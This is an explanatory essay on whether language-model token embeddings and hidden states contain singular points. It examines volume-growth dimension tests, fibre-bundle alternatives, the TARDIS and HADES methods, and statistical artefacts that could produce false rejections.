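# Singular points in neural representations and whether they correspond to model behaviour

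## What a singular point is, and what it could mean for a model's behaviour

A singular point of a space is a point near which the space does not look like ordinary flat space of one fixed dimension, such as the place where a thread joins a sheet of paper. Neural networks turn their inputs into vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Much of the theory about these vectors assumes the manifold hypothesis, which says that they lie near a smooth, low-dimensional surface without singular points. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, tested this hypothesis on the vocabularies of four open language models and rejected it at 33 to 68 entries in each. They also predicted that a model will respond less stably to a prompt that contains one of these entries than to an equivalent prompt without it, but they did not run that experiment. The prediction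 is worth testing but easy to test badly, because "the geometry breaks down here" can mean several different things.

### From text to probabilities

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. GPT-2, a small and much-studied model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For each token, the model stores a fixed vector called the token embedding, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2. A sentence enters the model as a sequence of embeddings, and a stack of layers then changes the vector at each position. Each layer adds one update that draws on earlier positions (attention) and another that depends on that position alone. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. The hidden state for the token "bank" therefore varies with the context, even though its embedding is always the same.

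To predict the next token, the model uses the final hidden state h to give every token in the vocabulary a score, w · h + b, where the vector w and the number b belong to that token. It exponentiates the scores, divides each result by the sum of them all to get probabilities, and draws the next token from these. The vocabulary is finite, but the function from vectors to probabilities is continuous and accepts any vectors, including the vast majority that correspond to no token.

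### Smooth spaces, and how they fail

A manifold is a space that looks like flat space near every point, with the same dimension throughout. The surface of a sphere is a two-dimensional manifold because any small enough patch of it is nearly a piece of a plane. In this literature the word also implies smoothness, so a shape with a spike or a crease is not a manifold. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) reports two examples in language models, where the vectors for the calendar months form a circle and those for historical years form a smooth curve.

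The local dimension at a point is the number of independent directions in which the space extends there. One can find it by measuring how the volume of a small ball grows with its radius r. *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold* (2016) states that in a d-dimensional manifold this volume grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling the radius therefore doubles the volume on a thread (d = 1) and quadruples it on a sheet (d = 2). The usual test for candidate singular points looks for places where the volume does not grow in this way.

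*Stratifying Reinforcement Learning with Signal Temporal Logic* (Curry and Speranzon, 2026) starts from a disc with a line attached to its rim. The local dimension is 2 inside the disc and 1 along the line. The joint has no single local dimension, because every ball around it, however small, contains parts of both the disc and the line. A stratified space is a space made of manifolds of different dimensions fitted together in this way. Formally, it is a nested chain of closed sets X₀ ⊆ X₁ ⊆ X₂ and so on, where the points added at each Xᵢ form a manifold of dimension i. In this example, X₀ contains the joint and the free end of the line, X₁ adds the rim and the rest of the line, and X₂ adds the interior of the disc.

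Dimension does not reveal every singular point. If two cones meet tip to tip, volume around the shared tip grows as r², just as it does on a flat sheet. The tip is singular because removing it cuts its surroundings in two, while a sheet with a point removed stays in one piece. Curry and Speranzon found a related problem with a room that opens onto a corridor. The estimated dimension at the joint was near 2, so a search for unusual dimensions would have missed the one point that mattered.

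At a cusp, only smoothness fails. On the curve y² = x³, two arms meet at the origin in the same direction and form a spike, but the curve could be pulled straight. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the tokens "ember" and "P" in Mistral-7B sit at cusps, and that ":" and "ly" sit at pinches like those between sausages in a chain. They rightly call these readings putative. The readings come from a three-dimensional picture of a 4,096-dimensional space, and reducing the dimensions can itself produce spikes and crossings. Also, only "ember" of the four tokens appears in their list of rejections for that model.

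The reach is a standard measure of how close a smooth space is to losing its smoothness. Aamari, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the Reach of a Manifold*, define it as the largest distance such that every point nearer than that to the space has exactly one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has reach 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. They prove that a small reach comes either from tight curvature or from a bottleneck, where two stretches of the space nearly touch. Neither is a singular point. An hourglass with an open neck one millimetre in radius is smooth, and its reach is at most a millimetre. Only when the neck closes does the reach fall to zero and the point become singular, and no measurement of limited precision can tell a closed neck from a very narrow one. Robinson and colleagues therefore describe a flagged token, meaning one at which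 their test rejects smooth structure, as either singular or highly curved. The bottleneck theorem suggests a third possibility, that two smooth sheets pass close to each other.

Their test also allows for a less restrictive shape, the fibre bundle. A long, narrow ribbon is an example. The area of ribbon inside a small circle of radius r grows as r², but once the circle is wider than the ribbon, the area grows only as r. The ribbon's length is the base, often interpreted as signal, and its width is the fibre, often interpreted as noise. A bundle has the same kind of fibre everywhere, so its apparent dimension can fall as the radius grows but cannot rise. If part of the ribbon thins to a thread, the shape is no longer a bundle, and the apparent dimension rises as a circle centred on the thread grows to include the wider part of the ribbon.

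### What a finite set of vectors can show

None of these shapes is literally present in a vocabulary. As Mabrok (2026) notes in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, a token-embedding table is a finite set of points. A finite set of distinct points is a zero-dimensional manifold with no singular points. A smooth curve can also run through any finite set of points if there is no limit on its length or how tightly it bends, which is why *Effective Theory Building and Manifold Learning* (2024) restricts the hypothesis to manifolds of limited volume and sufficient reach. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan fix the dimension, a maximum volume and a minimum reach in advance, then ask whether some manifold within those bounds lies close to the data. The answer may depend on the bounds chosen.

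The claim that a model's vocabulary has singular points is therefore a claim about an idealised space, from which Robinson and colleagues assume the tokens are randomly sampled. This assumption is fairly natural for hidden states, since anyone who doubts the result can run more text through the model and collect more points. It is less natural for embeddings. GPT-2 has only 50,257 tokens, so where the vocabulary is sparse, no further data will show what the space looks like between them.

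The answer also depends on scale. Around a point in the middle of Curry and Speranzon's corridor, the space looks one-dimensional up to a radius of about 0.3. A larger ball reaches the room, and the apparent dimension rises. In *A Type Theory of Sense*, Poernomo (2026) had a model continue a sentence about meeting people near a bank and measured how far apart four of the continuations lay. At a distance threshold of 0.40, the four were separate. At 0.60 they fell into two groups, one financial and one riverside, and at 0.70 they formed a single group.

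The scale should in principle be small compared with the reach, but *Effective Estimation of the Dimensions of a Manifold from Random Samples* (2022) notes that in practice one has little idea what the reach is. Aamari and colleagues show that unless one assumes a limit on how fast the curvature can change, the worst-case error in estimating the reach does not vanish, however many points one collects. Robinson and colleagues chose their scale by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens.

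Some of the disagreement about the manifold hypothesis is about which version is meant. The global version places all the data on one manifold of a single dimension, while the local version requires only that each small neighbourhood look smooth. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) responds to Robinson and colleagues by defending only the local version. That version allows a vocabulary's dimension to differ from region to region, but it would not allow a true joint or pinch, around which no neighbourhood looks smooth, however small.

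### Three things that get called a breakdown

Robinson and colleagues tested the embedding table. It stays fixed once training ends, and an irregularity in it belongs to a token regardless of context.

Hidden states form a separate cloud from the token embeddings, and its shape depends on the layer and the input text. Mabrok accepts that the embeddings are irregular but argues that hidden states lie on a smooth manifold from the first layer on. He took about 1,800 states per layer from six models and found very low curvature and a peak dimension of 19 to 22, in spaces of 768 to 2,048 dimensions. These figures summarise whole layers, so they would not show a few singular points. If hidden states were singular as rarely as GPT-2's tokens are flagged (68 in 50,257), a sample of 1,800 would contain only two or three. Curry and Speranzon report irregular points in the internal vectors of an agent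 that plays a simple grid game. They call those vectors tokens, but each one encodes a whole screenshot, so it is more like a hidden state than a word embedding.

The function that the model computes can also change abruptly. Its probabilities never jump, so "abruptly" here means steeply, with a small move of the hidden state changing the next-token distribution a great deal. For a small displacement δ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between the old distribution and the new one, is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. Here G = Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the list of next-token probabilities and the rows of W are the tokens' output vectors. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) uses the same kind of quantity and stresses that some directions are far more sensitive than others. The formula contains no term for where other hidden states lie, so the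 steepness at a point is separate from the shape of the cloud around it.

If the model always picks its most probable token, its output does jump, because the choice flips where two scores tie. Near-ties are common. Mabrok found the top two scores within 0.5 of each other (odds of at most about 1.65 to 1) at 40 to 51 per cent of positions. Robinson and colleagues flag only roughly one token in a thousand, so being near a tie cannot be what distinguishes those tokens.

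None of these breakdowns implies another. The smooth map t ↦ (t², t³) turns a straight line into a cusp, and dropping the first coordinate turns the cusp back into a line. A network's layers could likewise create irregularities that the embeddings lacked, or remove ones they had. A function can also be steep on a flat space or constant around a cusp. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, input singularities persist into the output of a generic network, but applying this result to a particular trained model requires further argument. Poernomo, whose theory starts from their findings, notes that a smooth space contains infinitely many paths, so smoothness alone does not determine how a text continues, and that a singular point need not split the possible continuations into separate groups.

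Singularities in the space of a network's weights are also a different subject. Work such as *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) studies the geometry of the training loss in that space.

### Four claims of rising strength

Anyone who says that singular points matter for behaviour is making some or all of these claims:

1. The point is real, and not an error of estimation.
2. It goes with a property of the language or the task. A flagged token might have several meanings, for instance, or a flagged game state might be one that the agent has to pass through.
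3. It goes with distinctive behaviour, even in comparison with matched controls, which are unflagged tokens or states of similar frequency, type and vector length.
4. It causes that behaviour, so that changing the geometry and nothing else would change what the model does.

Part of a result may reflect a real irregularity even when another part does not. Quemy (2026), in *A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings*, reran the test of Robinson and colleagues on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the tenth of the vocabulary with the shortest vectors. At small radii the median local dimension fell from 507 to 41, so the high dimensions came from a cluster of short vectors near the origin. The test's rejections fell only from 3 tokens to 2, and Quemy does not explain them.

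Matched controls matter because a token's odd position and a model's odd behaviour can share a cause unrelated to singular points. Glitch tokens are the standard example. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes how Rumbelow and Watkins found tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 that clustered near the centre of the embedding space and that the models could not repeat correctly. The accepted explanation is that these strings were common in the text used to build the vocabulary but rare in the training text, so the model never learned meaningful vectors for them. A study that compared glitch tokens with ordinary ones would find a strong link between geometry and behaviour, but the link would be due to too little training on those tokens.

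People tend to claim causation first. *Advancing mathematics research with generative AI* (2025) reports that the manifold hypothesis is violated and adds that the violation "may be one of several causes of model hallucinations". This moves from the weakest claim to the strongest without any intermediate claim.

A "pivot point" here is a position in a generated text, or in an agent's run, where the choice made strongly changes what follows. One finds pivot points by looking at behaviour, for example by resampling the token at that position many times and comparing the outcomes. The definition doesn't involve geometry, so whether pivot points coincide with singular points is an empirical question. Poernomo lists comparing pivot points with the tokens flagged by Robinson and colleagues as an open problem.

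## How candidate singular points are found

Comparing singular points with model behaviour requires a list of candidates, and what it means for a point to be on that list depends on how it was found. In a 2025 NeurIPS paper, Robinson and colleagues count how many tokens lie within each distance of a given token. On a smooth surface, this count rises predictably with distance, so they flag tokens whose counts do not follow this pattern.

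Earlier tools could not produce such a list. UMAP, a popular program for reducing high-dimensional data to a few dimensions, fits a smooth surface to any data, and Robinson and colleagues point out that the surface may need extreme curvature or a very high dimension. The test that Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan proposed in 2013 can in principle reject the hypothesis that data lie on a manifold, but it depends on constants whose values they did not give, so nobody can run it as it stands.

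The counting method grew out of 2024 work in which two of the three authors estimated the local dimension at each token of several models. Other researchers had usually assumed one dimension for a whole vocabulary. The estimates varied too much for all the tokens to lie on a single manifold, and most of the models had some tokens with an estimated dimension of 0, as if isolated from the rest. The 2024 work had no formal way to tell a real irregularity at a token from noise, and the later paper supplies one.

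### From distances to a slope

The procedure for one token has five steps:

1. Compute the distance from its embedding to every other embedding in the vocabulary.
2. For each radius r, count the tokens that lie within r.
3. Take the logarithm of the count and the logarithm of the radius, and plot one against the other. This is the volume growth curve.
4. Fit straight lines to stretches of the curve. The slope of each line estimates the local dimension over that range of radii.
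5. Test whether the slope changes from one stretch to the next by more than sampling noise would explain.

The slope estimates dimension because the volume of a small ball in a d-dimensional manifold is V = K rᵈ, where K is a constant. Taking logarithms gives

log V = log K + d log r,

which is a straight line with slope d. If the tokens are spread evenly, the number N of them inside the ball is proportional to V. The density of tokens then moves the line up or down without tilting it. Two radii are enough for a rough estimate:

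d ≈ log(N₂/N₁) / log(r₂/r₁).

If 10 tokens lie within distance 1 and 80 within distance 2, for example, the estimate is log 8 / log 2 = 3.

The first step takes almost all the computing time. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens, and storing an eight-byte distance for each takes roughly 20 gigabytes. This step took Robinson and colleagues about 12 hours per model on a desktop processor without a graphics card, and the remaining steps took minutes.

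In a vocabulary, the slopes are so steep that the useful range of radii is very narrow. One of the paper's examples in GPT-2 has a slope of about 53, so increasing the radius from 3.6 to 4.0 multiplies the number of neighbours by about 270. Doubling the radius would multiply it by 2⁵³, or about nine quadrillion, but the vocabulary has only 50,257 tokens. At a slope of 389, GPT-2's median at smaller radii, increasing the radius by 0.6 per cent multiplies the count by ten.

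Step 5 is needed because a finite sample never gives a perfectly straight line. For evenly scattered points and a true slope of d, the sampling error of a slope estimated from k neighbours is at best about d/√k. With 100 neighbours and a true slope of 53, two stretches of curve could easily differ by 5 or more without any change in the underlying space. The test turns each difference into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the slope were constant. Robinson and colleagues reject a constant slope when the p-value is below 0.001.

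### What a change of slope rules out

The manifold test assumes a manifold with no edge and at least a certain reach, and it uses only radii below that reach. Under these assumptions, the number of points within radius r grows as K rᵈ with a single value of d. Any clear change of slope on a log-log plot, up or down, is therefore evidence against such a manifold.

Gentle curvature has little effect on the slope. On the surface of an ordinary sphere, the area within straight-line distance r of a point is exactly πr², so the slope stays at 2 until the ball contains the entire sphere. On a circle, the slope rises only from 1 to about 1.10 as the radius grows to equal the reach. A sharp bend in the plotted curve requires something stronger, such as an edge, a change of dimension, or curvature so tight that the true reach is smaller than the assumed one.

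The ribbon from the previous section shows how an edge affects the slope. A circle of radius r around a point midway across a ribbon of width 2a lies inside the ribbon until r = a, and the slope up to there is 2. The slope then drops to about 1.36 at r = 1.2a and 1.09 at r = 2a, and it approaches 1 as the circle grows. Given enough points, the manifold test would reject the ribbon even though it is smooth everywhere. If the point is off centre, the curve has two bends, because the circle crosses one edge before the other. Robinson and colleagues draw this case on their conference poster, with one sharp corner and one subtle one.

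The ribbon would pass the fibre bundle test. Formally, a fibre bundle has a smooth map p from the whole space T onto a lower-dimensional base S, and the derivative of p has full rank everywhere. The points that p sends to the same point in S make up one fibre, so each fibre has dimension dim T − dim S. For the ribbon, dim T is 2 and dim S is 1.

Robinson and colleagues prove a bound on the volume of a ball of radius r around a point in such a space. Up to some radius ρ, which depends on the point, the volume grows at most in proportion to r^(dim T). Beyond ρ, the additional volume grows at most in proportion to (r − ρ)^(dim S), because a ball larger than the fibre can gain volume only along the base. They therefore hold that the slope can fall with radius but cannot rise.

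The conclusion that slopes never rise is slightly too strong. A large flat sheet with a straight edge is smooth and satisfies the definition of a fibre bundle, but the slope at a point near the edge can rise. It starts at 2 and falls to about 1.64 when the radius is one and a half times the distance to the edge. It then climbs back towards 2, because the edge cuts a very large disc in half, and the area of half a disc also grows as r². A straight edge can never remove more than half of a ball, so the effect is small compared with a slope of 50 or 400. It is a reason for caution only where the estimated dimension is low.

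The restriction to radii below the reach matters more. Suppose a ball is centred on one of two smooth, flat, parallel sheets a distance h apart. As the ball grows, the slope stays at 2 until the ball touches the other sheet, then jumps to 4 and gradually falls back towards 2. The reach of the pair is h/2, so a test confined to radii below the reach would stop well before the jump. However, Robinson and colleagues had to judge the reach by eye, and if they set it too high, two smooth sheets close together would look like a violation.

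### The tokens #, ¢ and $

The paper illustrates the method with three symbols from GPT-2's vocabulary.

The curve for # has no detectable bend. Its slope of about 53 is an estimate of the dimension there, but the straight line doesn't prove that the region around # is smooth. Robinson and colleagues stress that a failure to reject is uninformative, since the sample may be too small or the irregularity may not affect the count.

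The curve for ¢ bends once, at a radius of roughly 3.9, and becomes shallower. This is evidence against a manifold without an edge, but we would expect it from a fibre bundle. The area around ¢ could resemble the area around a point on the ribbon, with more directions available nearby than further out.

The curve for $ becomes shallower at a radius of about 3.8, which again is evidence against only the manifold hypothesis. At about 4.0 it becomes steeper, which is evidence against the fibre bundle hypothesis as well. One possible explanation is that the ball around $ has reached a part of the vocabulary with more dimensions than the region closest to $.

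These curves show what the test looks for, but the paper does not report any of the three symbols as flagged. Robinson and colleagues chose the symbols for illustration, and the symbols' p-values are above the threshold of 0.001. The dollar sign is therefore a poor starting point for testing whether flagged tokens cause odd behaviour.

### Results for four models

The figures below come from an earlier preprint of the paper. The preprint reports one manifold test and two fibre bundle tests, one for smaller radii and one for larger radii. The NeurIPS version reorganised these into two tests and added synthetic data, so its counts may differ.

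Besides GPT-2, the models are Llemma-7B, built for mathematics; Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model; and Pythia-6.9B, from a family made for research on training. These three have about seven billion parameters each. The quartiles are the values below which a quarter, a half and three quarters of the dimension estimates fall.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections (smallest p) | Fibre bundle rejections, smaller radii (smallest p) | Fibre bundle rejections, larger radii (smallest p) | Dimension quartiles, smaller radii | Dimension quartiles, larger radii |
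|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 (3 × 10⁻⁸) | 12 (9 × 10⁻⁶) | 7 (3 × 10⁻⁸) | 20, 389, 531 | 8, 14, 32 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 (5 × 10⁻⁹) | 0 | 1 (3 × 10⁻⁴) | 4,096, 4,096, 4,096 | 8, 11, 14 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 (3 × 10⁻⁷) | 1 (8 × 10⁻⁴) | 2 (8 × 10⁻⁵) | 9, 48, 220 | 5, 6, 9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 (2 × 10⁻⁷) | 0 | 0 | 2, 108, 235 | 2, 5, 145 |

The table gives two separate arguments against a manifold, one of which comes from comparing tokens with each other. At smaller radii in GPT-2, a quarter of the tokens have an estimated dimension of 20 or less and another quarter have 531 or more, so no manifold with a single fixed dimension can describe them all. The distribution of estimated dimensions has at least three peaks. On their poster, Robinson and colleagues label one group of tokens as numerals, months, weekdays and compass directions, another as single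 English words, and a third as mostly word fragments.

This argument works only against the global version of the manifold hypothesis, and the size of the spread is doubtful. Quemy's finding about short vectors near the origin suggests that GPT-2's median of 389 is far too high. Llemma-7B's three quartiles all equal 4,096, the number of coordinates in its embedding vectors, so the estimates appear to have reached the maximum possible dimension.

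The other argument concerns changes of slope at individual tokens, where the four models have 195 manifold rejections in total. Only 23 of these are also fibre bundle rejections, 19 of them in GPT-2. A smooth ribbon-like shape could still explain the other 172. The paper says that fibre bundle rejections are more common at larger radii and links this to words with several meanings, but its table lists 13 at smaller radii and 10 at larger radii.

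At a threshold of 0.001, a well-calibrated test rejects about one token in a thousand by chance, even if every token lies on a manifold. That would be about 165 rejections across these four vocabularies, where 195 were observed. Robinson and colleagues describe their p-values as accounting for multiple testing. Chance should explain almost none of the rejections if that correction covers every token in a vocabulary, but could explain most of them if it covers only the several comparisons at each token.

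The published p-values suggest that the less favourable reading is correct. Of the 195 rejections, 147 have p-values between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, and about 148 would be expected in that range by chance without correction for multiple testing. The excess is entirely below 10⁻⁴, where there are 48 rejections and chance would produce about 16. This calculation is rough because it assumes the p-values are accurate, but it still suggests that a behavioural experiment should begin with the 48 strongest cases rather than treat all 195 as equally likely to be real.

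The most cautious standard correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tokens in the vocabulary. Llemma-7B's strongest case, the token "clojure" (the name of a programming language), would then have a p-value of about 0.0001 and remain below the threshold. The strongest cases in the other three models would have p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, slightly above it.

Robinson and colleagues report that Llemma-7B and Mistral-7B have identical vocabularies, yet their lists of flagged tokens share no legible entries. They take this as evidence that training strongly shapes where the irregularities occur. That may be right, but two lists made up mostly of chance rejections would also fail to overlap.

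### Why the curve does not identify the type of singularity

A rejection indicates that the assumed smooth shape is wrong, but not which shape is right. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge this and say that any attempt to identify the type of singularity must come afterwards and use other methods.

The curve does little to constrain the answer. In 2025, Justin Curry and co-authors proved that a stratified space can produce nearly any volume growth curve that is piecewise linear and never decreases. Requiring that the curve never decrease excludes almost nothing, because a larger ball contains at least as many points as a smaller one inside it. Straight pieces can also approximate any smooth curve. Almost any curve a vocabulary could produce is therefore compatible with some stratified space.

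A simple construction in the plane makes this plausible. Draw a flat region around a point so that, at distance s from the point, the region covers an arc of angle θ(s). The arc has length θ(s)·s, and the area within distance r is the sum of all these arcs:

V(r) = ∫₀ʳ θ(s) s ds.

If θ is constant, the region is a wedge and V grows as r². If θ(s) = 3Ks, so that the angle grows with radius, then V(r) = K r³. This second region is a piece of the plane, two-dimensional at every interior point, but its growth curve has a slope of 3. One can bend the curve at any chosen radius by changing how quickly the region widens or narrows there. If the required arc is longer than a full circle, one can attach more sheets at the same point.

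The tip of this widening region is a cusp, and the slope there is higher than the dimension of the space. The curve y² = x³ also has a cusp, but the total length of its two arms within distance r of the cusp is close to 2r for small r, so the slope is about 1, just as on a smooth line. A bend where the slope rises from 1 to 2 could come from a thread that runs into a sheet, or from a single flat region that starts narrow and then widens faster. An increase in data density away from the point can also raise the slope.

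The labels "cusp" and "pinch" therefore cannot come from the growth curve. The theorem also makes growth curves weak evidence for stratified spaces, because that hypothesis allows almost any curve. The test can still provide evidence against the manifold and fibre bundle hypotheses, which restrict the possible curves.

### Methods that use shape as well as volume

Volume growth discards all information about direction. A hundred neighbours on one side of a ball's centre give the same curve as a hundred spread evenly around it, provided their distances from the centre match. Two other methods use this directional information.

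Julius von Rohrscheidt and Bastian Rieck introduced TARDIS in 2022. It examines a shell around each point, consisting of the data between an inner and an outer radius. On a thread the shell is two pieces, and on a sheet it is a ring. Where a thread meets the middle of a sheet, the shell is a ring plus a separate piece. Where two cones join at their tips, the shell is two rings, so TARDIS can detect this singular point, which volume growth misses.

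Real data consist of scattered points, so the method needs a way to decide what counts as a ring. It uses persistent homology, which links points that lie within some distance t of each other and records when separate pieces merge, when loops appear and when they fill in as t grows. TARDIS compares this record with one from a shell in flat space of the same estimated dimension, repeats the comparison for many pairs of inner and outer radii, and combines the differences into a score. A high score marks a candidate singular point. Because the record includes distances, it also captures some changes that leave the number of pieces and loops the same. At a cusp on a curve, for instance, the two pieces of the shell lie close together, whereas on a smooth line they lie on opposite sides of the point.

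The drawback is that the amount of computation grows quickly with dimension. To find the hollow centre of a shell in d-dimensional space, the standard method considers groups of d + 1 points that are all close to each other. For a sheet, this means groups of three, and 100 neighbours have 161,700 possible groups of that size. For a solid, it means groups of four, of which there are about 3.9 million. At dimension 14, GPT-2's median at larger radii, there are about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ possible groups of fifteen. The number of points needed to cover the shell also grows exponentially with the dimension. TARDIS is therefore best suited to data with few local dimensions and many samples.

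HADES, which Uzu Lim, Harald Oberhauser and Vidit Nanda introduced in 2023, avoids this computation. It finds the plane, of whatever dimension, that best fits a point's neighbours within a fixed radius. It then projects the neighbours onto the plane and tests whether they fill a disc evenly, as they would on a small patch of a smooth surface. Where two lines cross, the best-fitting plane is two-dimensional, but the points form an X and leave most of the disc empty. At a cusp on a curve, all the neighbours lie on one side. The edge of a smooth surface also leaves half the disc empty, so HADES, like the manifold test, can flag an edge as well as a true singularity. Lim and colleagues proved that the method works with high probability when manifolds of equal dimension cross cleanly.

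HADES scales better than TARDIS but still needs many neighbours around each point. Fitting a d-dimensional plane through a point takes at least d neighbours, and testing whether they fill the disc evenly takes many more. The neighbours must also be close enough to the point that the surface around it is nearly flat. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, HADES would be difficult to apply at a slope of 53 and probably infeasible at 389.

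Volume growth has no such minimum, because it uses only distances and can fit a line to a few dozen neighbours in any number of dimensions. It is therefore practical for token embeddings, although it distinguishes fewer shapes. TARDIS and HADES are better suited to hidden states, because the number of hidden states has no fixed limit.

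## How to rule out artefacts of estimation

All of these methods can flag a point on a smooth space. Volume growth is especially prone to this because it uses only distances. Its curve can bend because neighbours are scarce, the points are unevenly spread, or the chosen range of radii is unsuitable. The same weaknesses can hide a real singular point. Most of the checks take much less work than a behavioural experiment, so they should come first.

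### Too few neighbours

In d dimensions, the number of neighbours within radius r grows as rᵈ, so doubling the number means multiplying the radius by 2^(1/d). In two dimensions, the radius must grow by 41 per cent. In 14 dimensions, GPT-2's median at larger radii, it must grow by only 5 per cent, and in 389 dimensions, the median at smaller radii, by 0.18 per cent. If the number of neighbours grew as r³⁸⁹ across the whole vocabulary, the farthest token would be only 2.8 per cent further away than the nearest. Growth this steep can therefore apply only to a thin shell of distances, where a few tokens slightly out of place can change the estimated dimension a great deal.

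The points on a volume growth curve also depend on each other. The tokens within a radius of 4.01 include all those within 4.00, so if too many lie close by chance, every later count is too high as well. The curve then drifts from its line in a smooth arc that looks like a real bend. An ordinary line fit treats the points as independent, so its error bars are too narrow. Counting only the tokens in each successive shell avoids this.

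A token may have no neighbours over a wide range of radii, in which case its estimated dimension is 0. Robinson and colleagues describe such tokens as theoretically isolated, which would mean that the token space is in separate pieces. But in any finite sample, even one from a connected sheet, the estimate is 0 at every radius smaller than the distance to the nearest neighbour. A dimension of 0 is therefore weak evidence of a gap in the space unless that distance is much larger than the usual spacing between tokens.

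Deleting a random half of the vocabulary and repeating the test is a useful check. Halving every count lowers the log-log curve by log 2 without changing its slope, so a bend that comes from the shape of the space should stay at the same radius. A bend that comes from small counts will tend to vanish, or to move outwards and stay at the same neighbour count. The expected movement is again a factor of 2^(1/d). A shift of 5 per cent might be visible, but one of 0.18 per cent would not, so this check works best where the estimated dimension is low.

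### Uneven density

Suppose that data lie on a flat plane at a density of 1 point per unit area, except inside a disc of radius 1, where the density is 100. Centre a ball on a point 3 units from the middle of the disc. Until r = 2 the ball contains only sparse plane, and the slope is exactly 2. By r = 4 it has taken in the whole disc, and the expected count has gone from 4π to 115π. The average slope between those radii is

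log(115/4) / log(4/2) ≈ 4.8.

Just past r = 4 the slope drops to about 0.28, and then it climbs slowly back to 2. The space is a plane, which is a manifold, but with enough points the test would reject the manifold hypothesis because the slope changes. It would also reject the fibre bundle hypothesis because the slope rises.

Robinson and colleagues reasonably answer the worry that they overestimated the reach. If the true reach is smaller, they argue, any manifold that fits the data must be highly curved, so the rejection is still informative. That answer does not help here, because a plane has infinite reach. Their theorem allows the density to vary smoothly, but it describes the slope only at radii that are small compared with both the reach and the distance over which the density changes.

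Clumps of points can distort the estimated dimension, and so can the thinning of most clouds towards their edges. A steady gradient in density does little harm, because the extra points on one side of the ball make up for the missing ones on the other. Suppose 50,000 points were drawn from a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction of GPT-2's 768-dimensional embedding space. From a typical point, the slope, which estimates dimension, would be about 140 around the 50th neighbour and about 36 around the 25,000th. Both figures are far below 768, and the fall between them resembles the one expected from a fibre bundle. The median dimension also falls with radius in all four of the models that Robinson and colleagues tested, and some of that fall may be due to thinning.

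Quemy found a real example of a clump in GPT-2, a cluster of short vectors. These vectors lie near the origin, so they are all roughly distance R from any token that is itself at distance R from the origin, and a ball growing around that token takes them in almost together. If the ball holds 100 tokens at radius 0.99R and 1,100 at 1.01R, the log-log slope between those radii is about 120, whatever the dimension of the space. When the clump's location is known, the right check is to remove it and rerun the test, as Quemy did. Otherwise, the results have to be compared with those from a smooth synthetic cloud that has the same clumps.

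### One vocabulary, three dimensions

In 2024, Robinson, Dey and Shauna Sweet estimated the median dimension of Llemma-7B's vocabulary at 10.5. The later test gives 4,096 at smaller radii and 11 at larger ones. The 2024 estimate is close to 11, so it probably drew on a similar range of distances. The 4,096 is probably just the maximum possible for this model. At a dimension of 4,096, the number of neighbours would double whenever the radius grew by 0.017 per cent. The theorem of Robinson and colleagues about singularities reaching a model's output applies to Llemma-7B if the dimension is 11 but not if it is 4,096.

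The same figures make it puzzling that the test rejects a constant slope only 33 times for Llemma-7B. At least three quarters of the model's tokens have an estimated dimension of 4,096 at smaller radii, and at least three quarters have one of 14 or less at larger radii. At least half of the vocabulary, about 16,000 tokens, must therefore have both, which is a very large change of slope.

One possible explanation is that the steep slopes are estimated from very few neighbours. By the d/√k rule for sampling error, a difference between 4,096 and 14 would go unflagged at a threshold of 0.001 only if k, the number of neighbours, were about ten or fewer. Alternatively, the test may compare each token's change of slope with the usual change in that vocabulary, or the two dimension estimates may come from ranges of radii that the test does not compare directly. In any of these cases, an unflagged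 token is not necessarily smooth, which matters because later experiments need unflagged tokens as matched controls.

The choice of radii can also produce false rejections, since Robinson and colleagues set the upper limit by eye. Anyone who looks at the curves first may put the boundaries where the curves bend, and software that searches for the best place to split a curve does this automatically. If the software tries 20 independent split points at a threshold of 0.001, the chance of at least one false rejection is about 2 per cent, or 20 times the nominal rate. Neighbouring split points are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 0.001.

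The researcher should choose the radii on one half of the vocabulary, or on another model, and keep them fixed while testing the rest. The researcher should also report which tokens remain flagged when the radii change slightly in either direction. A token that is no longer flagged when the upper radius changes by 1 per cent is a poor candidate for an expensive experiment.

### How many rejections chance would produce

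There were 195 rejections in total, and uncorrected tests would produce about 165 by chance. The table below makes this comparison for each model. Its last column shows the results after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of false positives among the results kept.

| Model | Expected by chance at 0.001 | Reported manifold rejections | Of these, rises in slope | Kept at a 5 per cent false discovery rate |
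|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50 | 68 | 19 | 2 |
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 33 | 1 | 6 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 40 | 3 | 3 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50 | 54 | 0 | 4 |

The expected counts assume one test per token and no correction across the vocabulary. Under those assumptions, only GPT-2's count is unusually high, and chance would produce a count that high about 1% of the time. The preprint does not state how many tests its correction for multiple testing covers, or whether the correction also applies to the counts.

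In the list for GPT-2, the tokens "laughable" and "Thankfully" each appear twice with different p-values, so the 68 rejections cover only 66 tokens. This suggests that the test examined two changes of slope for each token. Correcting only for those two comparisons would leave about one token in a thousand rejected by chance, which is close to the observed rate in every model. This match is suggestive but not conclusive.

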